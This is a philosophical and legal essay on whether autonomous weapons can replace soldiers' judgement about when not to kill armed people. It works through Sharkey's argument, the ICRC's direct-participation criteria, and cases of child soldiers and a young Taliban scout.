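# Whether a machine can replace human judgement about when not to kill an armed person

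## The argument and the law it rests on

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against objects. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists missiles, radars and warships as targets, and adds that the weapons generally operate where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening.

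It can be wrong to kill someone even if they are carrying a weapon or taking part in fighting. Soldiers who come across such people sometimes hold their fire. These situations are exception cases, and the dispute is over whether a machine could take over the soldier's judgement in them. This question is narrower than much of the argument about autonomous weapons, which concerns civilians whom a machine might mistake for fighters.

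### Sharkey's passage

*Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), by the University of Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey, discusses wars against insurgents. Sharkey allowed that where every fighter wears a clear uniform, robots might raise problems not much different from those of ordinary bombardment. Insurgents wear no uniform, so an attacker has to work out who is fighting from what people do and what they seem to intend. Sharkey called this having a theory of mind, the psychologists' term for understanding other people's intentions and predicting what they will do. He then wrote that there are "an infinite number of circumstances where lethal force is inappropriate". He gave two examples, children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead, but no further detail about either.

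1. In a war against insurgents, the cues that separate a proper target from an improper one can be very subtle.
2. Reading those cues means understanding what other people intend, and humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot.
3. The circumstances in which killing would be wrong are unlimited in number, so nobody can list them for a machine beforehand.
4. Therefore people cannot hand the decision to kill over to a machine.

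Sharkey did not write out the second half of step 3, and his article's conclusion is weaker than step 4. He asked for a ban or severe restrictions until international discussions had considered how the weapons might pass an "innocents discrimination test", which leaves open the possibility that a machine could one day pass. But if the exceptions are endless and nobody can list them, it is hard to see what passing the test would involve.

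In 2009 Sharkey added that we do not fully understand how people read one another. He left that remark out when he reused the passage almost word for word in *Killing Made Easy* (2012). If nobody fully understands how people do this, engineers are unlikely to copy the ability soon, but nobody has good grounds to say that no machine could ever have it.

Sharkey later qualified what he had said about people in this comparison. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, warned that fast, automatic human reasoning "infers and invents causes and intentions". A watcher who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until the watcher looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. The 2009 premise therefore narrows to the claim that people can read intentions well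 if they have time to deliberate and can see the surroundings.

Combat experience supports the more modest version. Michael Schmitt, a lawyer at the US Naval War College, cites the American warship *Vincennes* in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), his reply to calls for a ban. The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

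### Three claims in one

Sharkey's few sentences run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The rules claim is that exception cases are not codifiable, meaning that nobody can state them in advance as rules that give the right answer when applied without further judgement. Sharkey started from the premise that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language. An instruction such as "if civilian, do not shoot" is therefore useless without a precise definition of a civilian, and the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant. Calling the cases "infinite" does not by itself show that they are uncodifiable, because one short rule can cover endlessly many cases, as a rule against shooting prisoners does. The philosophical arguments about codifiability concern whether the cases have enough in common for any such rule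 to fit them.

The detection claim is that a machine could not establish the facts it needs to apply its rules, even if the rules are good. In 2009 Sharkey listed cameras, infrared sensors, sonars, lasers and similar devices, and said they might establish that something is a human but not much else. Schmitt wrote four years later that modern sensors can determine an object's shape, speed, propulsion and material, listen to it, intercept its communications, and watch it for long periods until it is relatively isolated. That answers part of the claim, but most of these capabilities help to identify a vehicle or a known individual, and little on the list helps to determine whether a child is carrying a rifle willingly.

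The third claim is the authority claim, that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it had perfect rules and sensors. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Peter Asaro (2012) separates this claim from the other two by distinguishing the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them.

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, later separated some of these claims by listing three things that robots lack: adequate sensing, a definition of a civilian that programmers could code, and the common-sense reasoning needed to understand a battlefield. The missing definition belongs to the rules claim and the inadequate sensing to the detection claim. Common sense belongs partly to each, since a soldier uses it both to understand a situation and to recognise when a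 rule does not fit it. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, but conceded in a footnote that, as a scientist, he could not rule out a surprise.

The claim that machines cannot decide when to kill is easily confused with the claim that they should not. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey quotes Lee Fetterman, an American colonel who ran training and doctrine for an army modernisation programme. Fetterman says that deciding to kill is the function robots cannot perform for us, then immediately rephrases it as "the function we should not allow them to perform for us". Different evidence bears on the two claims. A machine's success in realistic trials would count heavily against the detection claim, but it would not affect the authority claim. It would also weaken the practical force of the rules claim if the machine had learned from examples rather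 than from a written definition.

### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Sharkey offered both of his examples as problems of distinction, the legal duty to attack only fighters and military objects. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but Schmitt treats the relevant provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

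A lawful target is a person or object that the law of armed conflict permits a party to attack. Enemy combatants are lawful targets and civilians are not, with one large exception. Under Article 51(3) a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC published guidance on what that means in 2009, and Asaro quotes its three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
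- Direct causation: the harm should follow in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another. A man who shoots to defend himself against unlawful violence does not meet this condition.

The last condition depends on the purpose of an act, so Sharkey's premise about reading intentions applies here too. According to the ICRC's guidance, the three conditions together permit a reliable distinction. Asaro doubts this. He points out that the ICRC calls them guidelines, not rules, and argues that applying them takes a sophisticated understanding of tactics, causes and local circumstances.

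Fighters are also protected from attack when they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt explains that the doubt must be enough to make a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances hesitate, given the information available at the time, the danger to the attacker's own side and the chance of another opportunity.

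All of these rules are restrictions. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, but it does not require them to attack every one they find. A soldier who sees an enemy fighter and lets him go has generally broken no rule of distinction, though he may have disobeyed an order. Commanders can restrict attacks further through rules of engagement, which are military orders on when troops may use force and are often stricter than the law.

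In Sharkey's examples, distinction may protect the children, if carrying an empty rifle under compulsion does not count as taking part in the fighting. It probably does not protect the insurgents. If they belong to an armed force, digging a grave does not put them hors de combat, so the reason it is wrong to kill them must be something other than the duty to spare civilians. A machine that attacked whenever the law allowed could obey every rule above and still fire on the burial. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raise the general worry that strict compliance with the law could make autonomous weapons incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind it. The usual requirement that an autonomous weapon comply with the law is therefore too weak for at least some exception cases.

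### What "replace" can mean

How strongly the three claims count against a machine depends on how much of a soldier's judgement it takes over. It may advise a person who makes the choice, or it may select the target and attack by itself. A veto-only machine falls between these, because it can stop an attack that a person has ordered but cannot start one.

Sharkey ranks five levels of human control, which the table sets beside these arrangements.

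| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Machine's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | None in the choice |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Advises |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Advises, in form |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Decides unless stopped |
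| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable | Decides |

Sharkey rejects level 3, where a person has the last word, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions and stop looking for contrary evidence. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Time pressure makes the problem worse at level 4. His example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people.

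Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use nearly the same scale, but at their fourth level a supervisor can override the program and abort the attack, and they do not mention restricted time. This difference could be important in practice, because a supervisor with ten minutes and a clear picture might notice a funeral but would probably miss it with only a few seconds.

The veto-only machine appears nowhere on the scale, because the veto at level 4 belongs to the human. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, software that blocks a robot's proposed lethal action if a coded rule forbids it, has a machine veto, but it is part of a robot that proposes its own attacks. Sharkey's point about endless exceptions has much less force against a veto-only machine. If a deciding machine's rules leave out an exception, it may kill someone it should have spared, whereas the same omission in a veto-only machine leaves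 the decision with the person who ordered the attack, as it would have been without the machine. A veto-only machine may still block an attack that soldiers urgently need, and a person who expects it to catch mistakes may take less care, which would be another form of automation bias.

People can also exercise their judgement early, by choosing where and when to release a weapon. Schmitt argues that even a system that cannot tell civilians from combatants can be lawful where there are no civilians, as when a force uses it against tanks in a remote desert or launches it from warships on the high seas, far from shipping lanes. Sharkey similarly accepts that accurate human targeting keeps the BLU-108 within the law. This munition's warheads seek out hot objects, such as vehicles, within a limited area. But early judgement works badly for exception cases because many arise after the plan is made,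 as when a fighter surrenders or a group of armed men turns out to be carrying a coffin. This is presumably why Sharkey's level 1 requires a person who can perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned, and who can call it off.

### Whether the law itself requires a human

Asaro offers the fullest legal support for the authority claim. He argues that the law of armed conflict presupposes human agents. Its rules need interpretation at several levels, and it requires combatants to consider deliberately the loss of life and property their actions may cause, without prescribing a specific calculation. He compares this with a court, where due process includes the right to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to human understanding. Replacing the judge with a program would, in his view, destroy that right however accurate the program's verdicts were. Similarly, he argues,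 a commander may delegate military authority to another responsible human, whom the commander must then supervise, but a machine is not a responsible agent. Asaro concludes that even if a machine makes measurably fewer errors than people do, it can serve as an adviser, and a person should still review its choice of target.

The obvious reply is that the law sets standards of conduct and does not name who or what must meet them. Article 48 gives this some support, since it places the duty to distinguish on "the Parties to the conflict" and does not mention the individual soldier. Practice also gives it some support. Schmitt notes that pilots commonly fire missiles at targets beyond visual range, without any human reading of the target's intentions, and that nobody seriously calls those missiles unlawful in themselves. On this view, soldiers and machines should be judged by the same measure,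 which is how often they attack someone they should not. Asaro anticipates this comparison and objects that it treats the soldier as a "black box", judged by results alone.

The same disagreement continued in 2025. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defends comparing humans with machines, which some critics reject outright. Two of those critics, Schwarz and Renic, argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that states made this law with human capacities and limitations in mind, so that flawed humans and flawed law suit each other. Because they do not claim that humans are especially good, their argument is more cautious than Asaro's and harder to refute by citing massacres that humans have committed.

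The reply seems stronger as an account of current law. Asaro describes the requirement for human judgement as implicit and wants a treaty to make it explicit. His best evidence is probably the rule on doubt. Schmitt, who opposes a ban, concedes that a threshold based on human reasonableness is awkward to translate for a machine. But a court could still ask, after an attack by a machine, whether a reasonable person would have hesitated, so a human standard does not by itself require a human to apply it at the moment of firing. Asaro must also show that the law requires deliberation as well as the right result, and measuring error rates will not settle that disagreement.

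Even if Asaro is right, his legal argument only partly addresses the exception cases. It would require a person to decide whether to fire on the insurgents at the graveside, but the law would still allow that person to fire.

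## A child carrying an empty rifle

In Sharkey's first example, a child has been forced to carry an empty rifle. An obvious possible motive is to draw enemy fire. In *Killing Them Softly*, a student paper at the US Naval War College, Barnes (2005) quotes the analyst P. W. Singer, who says that children are valuable in battle as "extra targets" for the enemy to spend ammunition on. A child with an empty rifle would serve that purpose and could not shoot his captors.

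### Which fact makes the killing wrong

Philosophers call a person liable to defensive harm when he has lost his right not to be harmed, so that harming him does him no wrong. In *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, Sutherland (2023) says the harm must also be necessary and proportionate to averting an unjustified threat. Killing the child Sharkey describes does not meet that condition, because his rifle is empty and his death would avert nothing beyond whatever help he gives as a decoy.

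As long as the rifle is empty, the case against killing its carrier changes little if he volunteered or is an adult. A child who volunteered would bear some responsibility for drawing fire away from his comrades, but that is a very weak reason to kill him. An adult lacks a child's special claim to leniency, but if he was forced to carry the rifle, he too is there against his will, and killing him would be just as pointless.

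If the rifle were loaded, the child might kill someone within seconds, and most people think a soldier may shoot him if nothing else will stop him. His youth and coercion would then become important because they would be the remaining reasons to hold back. In Sharkey's case, the fact that the rifle is empty is almost enough by itself to make shooting the child wrong, but it is also the fact an observer is least likely to discover. A soldier who reasonably mistakes the empty rifle for a loaded one and shoots has killed someone who did nothing to forfeit his life, though few people would blame the soldier.

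### Threat or responsibility

How a soldier may fight a coerced child with a loaded rifle depends on what makes anyone liable to be killed. On orthodox just war theory, people make themselves liable by posing a threat. A child soldier poses the same threat as an adult with the same weapon, so soldiers may fight both in the same way.

In *Child Soldiers*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2006) rejects this theory because it has an unacceptable implication outside war. If someone attacks you without justification and you fight back, you threaten your attacker, so the theory implies that he may kill you in self-defence. A threat must therefore at least be unjust to justify killing the person who poses it.

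McMahan argues that posing an unjust threat is not enough to make someone liable to be killed. Suppose I drug a man so that he cannot help doing whatever he is told, and I direct him to kill an innocent woman. She can save herself by killing either of us. Nearly everyone thinks she should kill me, although he is the one attacking her, which suggests that responsibility for a threat matters more than posing it. McMahan also claims that the drugged man, whom he calls a nonresponsible threat, is not liable at all. He reasons that we may not kill an innocent bystander to save ourselves, and that the drugged man differs from a bystander only in his causal role, which he did not choose. The woman may therefore do to him only what she may do to a bystander.

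McMahan admits that this conflicts with common intuition, including his own, and concludes that the intuition is unjustified. A critic could instead start from the intuition and argue that if almost everyone believes the woman may kill the drugged man, perhaps being the one about to kill her does make a moral difference, even when nobody chose it.

Some child soldiers resemble the drugged man. McMahan imagines armed men who force an eight-year-old to kill his best friend in front of their village, then abduct and indoctrinate him. A few years later they drug him and send him to fight. If the boy lacks the moral resources to resist, only the need to prevent a much greater evil could justify attacking him. His opponents would have to accept greater risks to spare him, and their commander might have to choose tactics that would predictably get more of them killed.

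McMahan doubts that most child soldiers are like this boy. The law counts everyone under 18 as a child, and a 17-year-old has much the same capacity for moral agency as a 19-year-old. He thinks it more reasonable to say that child soldiers have reduced responsibility and therefore reduced liability. Killing a child may then be disproportionate to a military goal that would justify killing a willing adult, and soldiers may have to take risks for the child that they would not have to take for the adult.

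He then raises a problem for his own proposal. Someone takes a pill expecting a pleasant high, but it makes him hallucinate and attack a stranger. His fault is slight, yet if one of them must die, it seems fair that it should be him. By the same reasoning, justice cannot require even one soldier with a just cause to die in order to spare a child who is slightly responsible. The remaining reason to spare the child is mercy towards someone who has hardly had a chance at life, and McMahan is unsure whether mercy is a moral requirement. "I know of no formula for the resolution of such conflicts," he writes, which is a problem for anyone hoping to program one.

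Sutherland argues that restraint is a duty of justice. She considers capping how much harm a slightly responsible attacker may suffer, but rejects this because the permitted harm might be too little to stop him. She thinks his degree of responsibility determines how much harm he may suffer before the defender must bear some burden to spare him more. She adapts a case from Robert Nozick in which a man falls down a well towards someone trapped at the bottom, who can save himself only by vaporising the falling man with a ray gun. If the trapped person could instead catch the man and survive with a broken arm, Sutherland thinks he would have to. Soldiers would similarly have to accept some risk, and perhaps some injury, to spare child soldiers.

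Her case depends on child soldiers being partly responsible. She notes that many are teenagers, that in some conflicts more than half enlisted voluntarily, and that former child soldiers often express guilt. That guilt is weaker evidence of responsibility than it seems. Thomason's *Guilt and Child Soldiers* (2016) defends it as appropriate but denies that it is self-censure, so a child may reasonably feel guilty without having been responsible in the sense that liability requires.

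Both philosophers allow soldiers to kill children in some circumstances, and they disagree mainly about whether the reason for restraint is justice or mercy. This matters in practice because an army can demand what justice requires and discipline soldiers who ignore it, but it is harder to demand mercy. Neither view makes youth essential. Coercion also reduces the responsibility of an adult whose captors are holding his family, and a 16-year-old volunteer with a loaded rifle may be more liable than he is. Many ordinary conscripts are frightened or misinformed too, so a theory that protects children because they bear little responsibility may also protect much of the enemy's army.

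### What soldiers and armies have done

In one encounter Barnes describes, a militia called the West Side Boys, made up largely of children, surrounded a squad from the Royal Irish Regiment in Sierra Leone in 2000. The squad's commander was unwilling to fire on "children armed with AKs", and the militia took the soldiers prisoner. Sixteen days later British special forces and paratroopers freed them in a fight that killed between 25 and 150 of the militia, probably including some of the children the commander had spared.

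In April 2003 an American battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Chris Holden entered the Iraqi city of Karbala. Scouts had reported that the defenders were sending children to collect weapons from fallen fighters. The rules of engagement required soldiers to fire warning shots over the heads of women and children, but self-defence took priority. Two boys aged between eight and ten came out to get a grenade launcher. The soldiers warned them repeatedly, but the boys picked it up, and the soldiers shot them both dead.

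Barnes writes that the boys acted "defiantly" and left the soldiers no choice. Her source is an interview with Holden two years later, and boys who were more afraid of the men behind them than of the Americans could have behaved the same way. The defenders had sent them to fetch the weapon, not to fire it. But if the boys had retrieved the grenade launcher, someone could soon have fired it, so the soldiers may have been right to shoot even if they misread the boys.

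People can also miss a threat in a child who carries no visible weapon. Barnes retells a Vietnam veteran's story of two smiling little girls who ran towards his unit with their arms out. The soldiers fired and the girls exploded, because someone had fitted them with bombs. The story rests on one conversation from about 1973, but the problem has persisted. *Encountering Children in Conflict Zones* (Jones, 2016) quotes the writer Scott Gates, who thinks trained soldiers can do little more than guess whether a nearby child is a suicide bomber. Jones collected accounts from former British soldiers who served in Bosnia, Sierra Leone and Afghanistan, and stresses that they reacted to children individually. There may be no single human standard for a machine to match.

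Barnes wants training to produce a "confident and automatic response" to armed children, because hesitation could get a soldier killed. Such training would probably protect soldiers, but it also weakens the contrast between human judgement and a program, since a soldier who fires as he was drilled to is applying a rule that someone else wrote beforehand.

Canada adopted a more restrained doctrine on child soldiers. The Canadian Armed Forces (2017) said it followed discussions with Roméo Dallaire, a senator and retired general, about his encounters with child soldiers. It was meant to maximise the safety of both Canadian troops and child soldiers, which gives little direction when the two conflict. According to Legion Magazine's *Doctrine on child soldiers is first of its kind*, troops should de-escalate confrontations where possible and, if they must fight, engage the adults first. They keep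 the right to defend themselves "even from a child soldier", and must be prepared to use deadly force to protect others or accomplish the mission.

The permission to shoot depends on the threat, as in orthodox just war theory. A responsibility theory would recommend the instruction to shoot adults first, since the adults are often coercing the children. The doctrine's stated reason is tactical, because a unit of children often breaks up or surrenders without its leaders. A programmer could write this rule down, provided the machine could tell who the adults were.

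This doctrine remains current. The Dallaire Centre of Excellence's *Canadian Armed Forces Responses to Preventing the Unlawful Recruitment* (2024), a short guide for planners, says that a 2023 note on preventing recruitment supplements the 2017 document, which still covers encounters. It also cites 7,622 cases of unlawful recruitment and use of children that the United Nations verified in 2022. One of its questions for planners is whether armed groups that use child soldiers are present. The answer could change how a soldier or a machine should interpret a small figure with a rifle.

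### What anyone could know from a distance

A sensor can register a person's height, an object shaped like a rifle, the direction of its barrel and the sound of a shot. Sharkey wrote in 2009 that laboratory systems for recognising faces and expressions did not work on people moving in real time, and that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, so some of those limits have probably eased.

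An observer has to infer age and coercion from appearance and behaviour. Height and build suggest that someone is a child, but they do not distinguish a boy of 17 from a man of 19. An armed adult walking behind a group of children suggests coercion, as does a child who keeps looking back at him. These are the subtle cues Sharkey had in mind, and a soldier who knows the area may well read them better than a program can. But a child who volunteered can also be frightened, and can look much like one who was forced to fight.

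Other facts are hidden from any distant observer, including whether the rifle has a round in its chamber, whether someone threatened the child's parents a year ago, and whether the child would pull the trigger. A missing magazine does not prove that the chamber is empty. Even the Canadian definition of a child soldier depends partly on hidden facts, because recruitment without proof of age or the parents' informed consent can be unlawful. An informer or an intercepted order might reveal some of these facts, but a machine could receive that information as easily as a person could.

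Sharkey's example therefore shows, at most, that humans are better than machines at recognizing coercion, and it does not show that they are better at telling whether a rifle is empty. It is better evidence about how to act when the decisive fact cannot be known.

### A threshold for firing

That decision can be set out as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the child is a real threat, meaning that the rifle is loaded and the child will use it. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful killing, in which the child was no threat, and *T* the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *pT*. Firing is the less costly choice when *pT* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

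*p* > *W* / (*W* + *T*).

Suppose, for illustration, that one human life counts as 1, so *W* = 1, and that a real threat, if left alone, kills each exposed person with a probability of one half. For a soldier on his own, *T* is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If a machine valued at a hundredth of a life takes his place, *T* falls to 0.005 and the threshold rises to 0.995.

This formula treats killing a real threat as not wrong at all, as the orthodox theory roughly does. Including a term *K* for the wrong of killing someone who really is a threat allows for differences in responsibility. The threshold becomes *W* / (*W* + *T* − *K*), and if *K* is at least as large as *T*, no probability is high enough to justify firing. *K* might be 0 for a willing adult and 0.25 for a partly responsible child. If McMahan is right that a nonresponsible threat has the same protection as a bystander,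 *K* for such a child is 1.

| Who is exposed | *T* | Willing adult (*K* = 0) | Partly responsible child (*K* = 0.25) | Nonresponsible child (*K* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Never fire |
| Machine alone | 0.005 | 0.995 | Never fire | Never fire |
| Soldier and four other people | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Machine and four people | 2.005 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

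The last column is probably too permissive. It allows a killing whenever it is expected to save more than one life, and most people would want to save many more before they killed a bystander. The figures also leave out warnings, retreat and non-lethal weapons. Barnes thinks non-lethal weapons would probably have subdued the boys in Karbala without killing them, though she warns that these weapons are not necessarily safe for someone so small.

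### Whether a machine can afford to wait

The jump from 0.67 to 0.995 illustrates an argument that the roboticist Ronald Arkin makes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He says that robots can act conservatively when they are unsure of a target because they don't need to protect themselves, and a commander can sacrifice one if necessary. Soldiers may shoot before they are sure of a target, but a robot could follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and accept risk to itself to protect noncombatants.

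This is a strong argument for a machine on its own. The machine can even test whether the rifle is loaded by letting the child pull the trigger. If nothing happens, the rifle was probably empty, and if it fires, the army loses some equipment. A soldier cannot reasonably run the same test, because he would be risking his life.

The advantage mostly disappears when the machine is guarding people. When four people need guarding, replacing the soldier with a machine raises the threshold for a willing adult only from 0.29 to 0.33, because nearly all of the danger falls on them. Suppose that one armed child in four has an empty rifle and the rest would shoot, so that *p* is 0.75. Under these assumptions, a soldier alone should not shoot a partly responsible child, but a soldier or machine guarding four people should, even though one in four of the children killed would have been carrying an empty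 rifle.

Even if nobody else is nearby, a child whom the machine spares may kill someone the next day. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that, *T* rises to 0.105 and the threshold for a willing adult falls from 0.995 to about 0.90. Mégret's *Targeting Child Soldiers* discusses a question raised at a conference about whether one would agree to a drone strike on a child whom officials judged a grave security threat. The child poses no threat to the drone, so the only reason for such a strike would be predicted harm to people elsewhere.

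A high threshold also helps only if the machine's estimate of *p* is reliable. A program that gives every levelled rifle a 0.999 chance of being a real threat will fire at a threshold of 0.995 as readily as at 0.67. To be trusted at a threshold of 0.995, it would have to be wrong less than once in every 200 times it was that confident, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect enough real encounters to check. Opponents who learned that lone machines never fired on children would also have a reason to give more children loaded rifles.

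Arkin's own conditions narrow the argument further. He wants robots to comply with the law better than soldiers do "without mission performance erosion", but waiting will sometimes impair the mission. He also regards ethical robots as a distant prospect, suited to narrow situations in wars between states. He does not see them as a near-term goal for counterinsurgency, the setting of Sharkey's example of the child with the empty rifle.

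A person operating an unmanned vehicle by remote control is not risking his life either. Sharkey pointed out in 2009 that the operators who made the final decision to fire from armed drones were thousands of miles away in Nevada. Arkin has other reasons for preferring machines, including their freedom from fear and anger. But the argument from waiting supports moving the soldier out of danger, and supports removing his judgement as well only when the radio link fails or events move too fast for him to follow.

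## A young girl scouting for the Taliban

In 2004 a team of American soldiers in Afghanistan met a girl who was helping the enemy find them. She looked harmless, whereas the child in Sharkey's example is harmless but looks dangerous. Although she carried no weapon, her case belongs here because exception cases include unarmed people who take part in fighting, and she probably lost civilians' legal protection by helping the enemy.

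Paul Scharre describes an encounter from his time as an Army Ranger in *Army of None*, his book about autonomous weapons. He later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. His sniper team climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border at night to watch for Taliban fighters crossing. The rocks hid them badly, and at daybreak a farmer saw their heads, but they stayed where they were. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around them, often glancing their way. The soldiers heard chirping, which they took for her whistling to the goats. They later realised that it came from a radio she was using to report their position.

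She left, and Taliban fighters came soon afterwards. The soldiers saw them first, and in the firefight the attackers died or ran. The noise brought out the whole village, and the team called for a rescue force because they feared the crowd would overrun them. Back at their safe house, they discussed what they would do differently next time, and nobody suggested shooting the girl. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, the transcript of a talk about the book, Scharre says they did consider seizing any civilian who found them and searching for a radio.

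In a review of the book, Burt (2018) writes that the soldiers moved to a safer area after deciding to spare the girl, which makes restraint look less dangerous than it was. In Scharre's account, they stayed and had to fight. But shooting her might not have helped them much. The farmer had already seen the team, and a rifle shot would probably have roused the village, as the later firefight did. All of this rests on one participant's account, published about 14 years after the event.

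### Whether she was a lawful target

Scharre holds that killing the girl would have been legal but wrong. He says the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants, and that her behaviour made her one. He is right about age, but "combatant" is imprecise. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities is still a civilian, and loses protection from attack only while participating. A combatant may be attacked even while asleep, but a machine that classified the girl as a combatant and shot her at home that evening would have broken the law.

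Her act had to meet all three of the ICRC's conditions. The first is the threshold of harm, and the ICRC counts sending tactical targeting information for an attack as military harm. The harm only has to be likely. Experts the ICRC consulted discussed a close parallel, a civilian woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover to show the attacking forces the troops' position.

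Direct causation is harder to establish, because the girl could not hurt anyone herself and meets this condition only if she was an integral part of a coordinated operation. People who make ammunition or cook for the troops do not meet it, but one of several lookouts at an ambush does, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. If the fighters sent the girl up the mountain to locate the soldiers before an attack, she was their lookout. If a relative sent her to see who was up there, and the fighters decided to attack only after hearing her report, the link is weaker. Their quick arrival suggests that they were waiting for her report, but doesn't prove it.

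The ICRC judges the remaining condition, belligerent nexus, by the objective purpose of the operation, not by each participant's state of mind. Its experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers making split-second decisions cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives. Young children and civilians forced to take part can therefore lose their protection from attack. Applying this condition depends less on inferring what a person is thinking than Sharkey assumes in his argument.

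The ICRC makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. A lawyer could try to bring the girl under this exception, since a five-year-old might have thought that she was playing a game. But the ICRC makes the exception because such people are not really performing an action at all. The exception probably does not cover the girl, because walking around a group of soldiers and reporting on them is an action, even if she had no idea what would follow.

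Scharre's legal claim is therefore plausible given what he later understood about the girl, but much weaker given what the soldiers knew as they watched her. The presumption that protects civilians in cases of doubt probably still covered her then. The soldiers found her story about the goats unconvincing, but they also thought the radio was a whistle, and an innocent child might well stare at armed strangers on a mountain. A soldier who fired then could have acted unlawfully, even though later evidence would have shown that she was a lawful target.

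A machine with a radio receiver might have picked up the girl's transmission immediately and identified her as a combatant. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians. But a machine that made this distinction perfectly would have been a greater threat to this girl than one that could not detect her radio.

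The criteria for direct participation are disputed. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and so defines direct participation too narrowly. A wider definition would only make it easier to target the girl.

### Whether the law itself requires restraint

Even if the girl was a lawful target, the law may have limited what the soldiers could do to her. In Part IX of its guidance, the ICRC states that force against a lawful target "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". In one of its examples, which is close to Scharre's case, an unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and uses a radio or mobile phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the other side firmly controls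 the area, its troops may be able to capture him without extra risk to themselves or bystanders, and in that case the ICRC thinks they should not kill him.

The ICRC bases this on two general principles. Military necessity permits only the force needed to defeat the enemy, and humanity forbids any suffering beyond that. It also cites Israel's High Court, which ruled that forces may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use less harmful means. The court accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for the soldiers.

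In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, the law professor Ryan Goodman (2013) reaches a similar conclusion from the text of Additional Protocol I. Article 35 bans superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, and Goodman argues that by accepting this ban, states agreed to prohibit the manifestly unnecessary killing of enemy fighters. He also reads Article 41 as protecting fighters who are completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy. In one of his examples, a fighter with a handgun is hiding at the bottom of a well, with no provisions and no rope. The platoon above is in no hurry, but its commander tells his soldiers to drop three grenades into the well. Goodman's rule would forbid this, though it applies only where capture or injury would be equally effective and would not endanger the attackers.

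The best-known opponent is W. Hays Parks, an American colonel, who subtitled his article on Part IX "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Parks and other critics trace the idea to one man, Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, and say that it was flatly rejected in the 1970s. Goodman calls this history a serious oversimplification at best, though he agrees that the ICRC overlooked most of the evidence for its own position. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) objects to Goodman's use of a passage by a writer named Meyrowitz. The passage is about weapons that disable a soldier and also make his later death inevitable, not about the choice to kill someone instead of capturing him.

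Schmitt (2010), in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*, makes the more basic objection that military necessity is not a separate limit on operations. He argues that states weighed it against humanity when they wrote the rules, so each rule is already a compromise between the two, which only states can change. If he is right, anyone who applies the two principles again on top of the rules counts humanity twice. Schmitt acknowledges that he took the opposite view of necessity in 1997.

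Schmitt's position leaves Goodman room to argue. Schmitt accepts that the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision, protects people under "the laws of humanity" where no written rule applies, and he concludes that an action is not necessarily lawful just because no rule prohibits it. The ICRC maintains that, apart from bans on certain weapons and methods, the treaties contain no rule on how much force a soldier may use against a lawful target.

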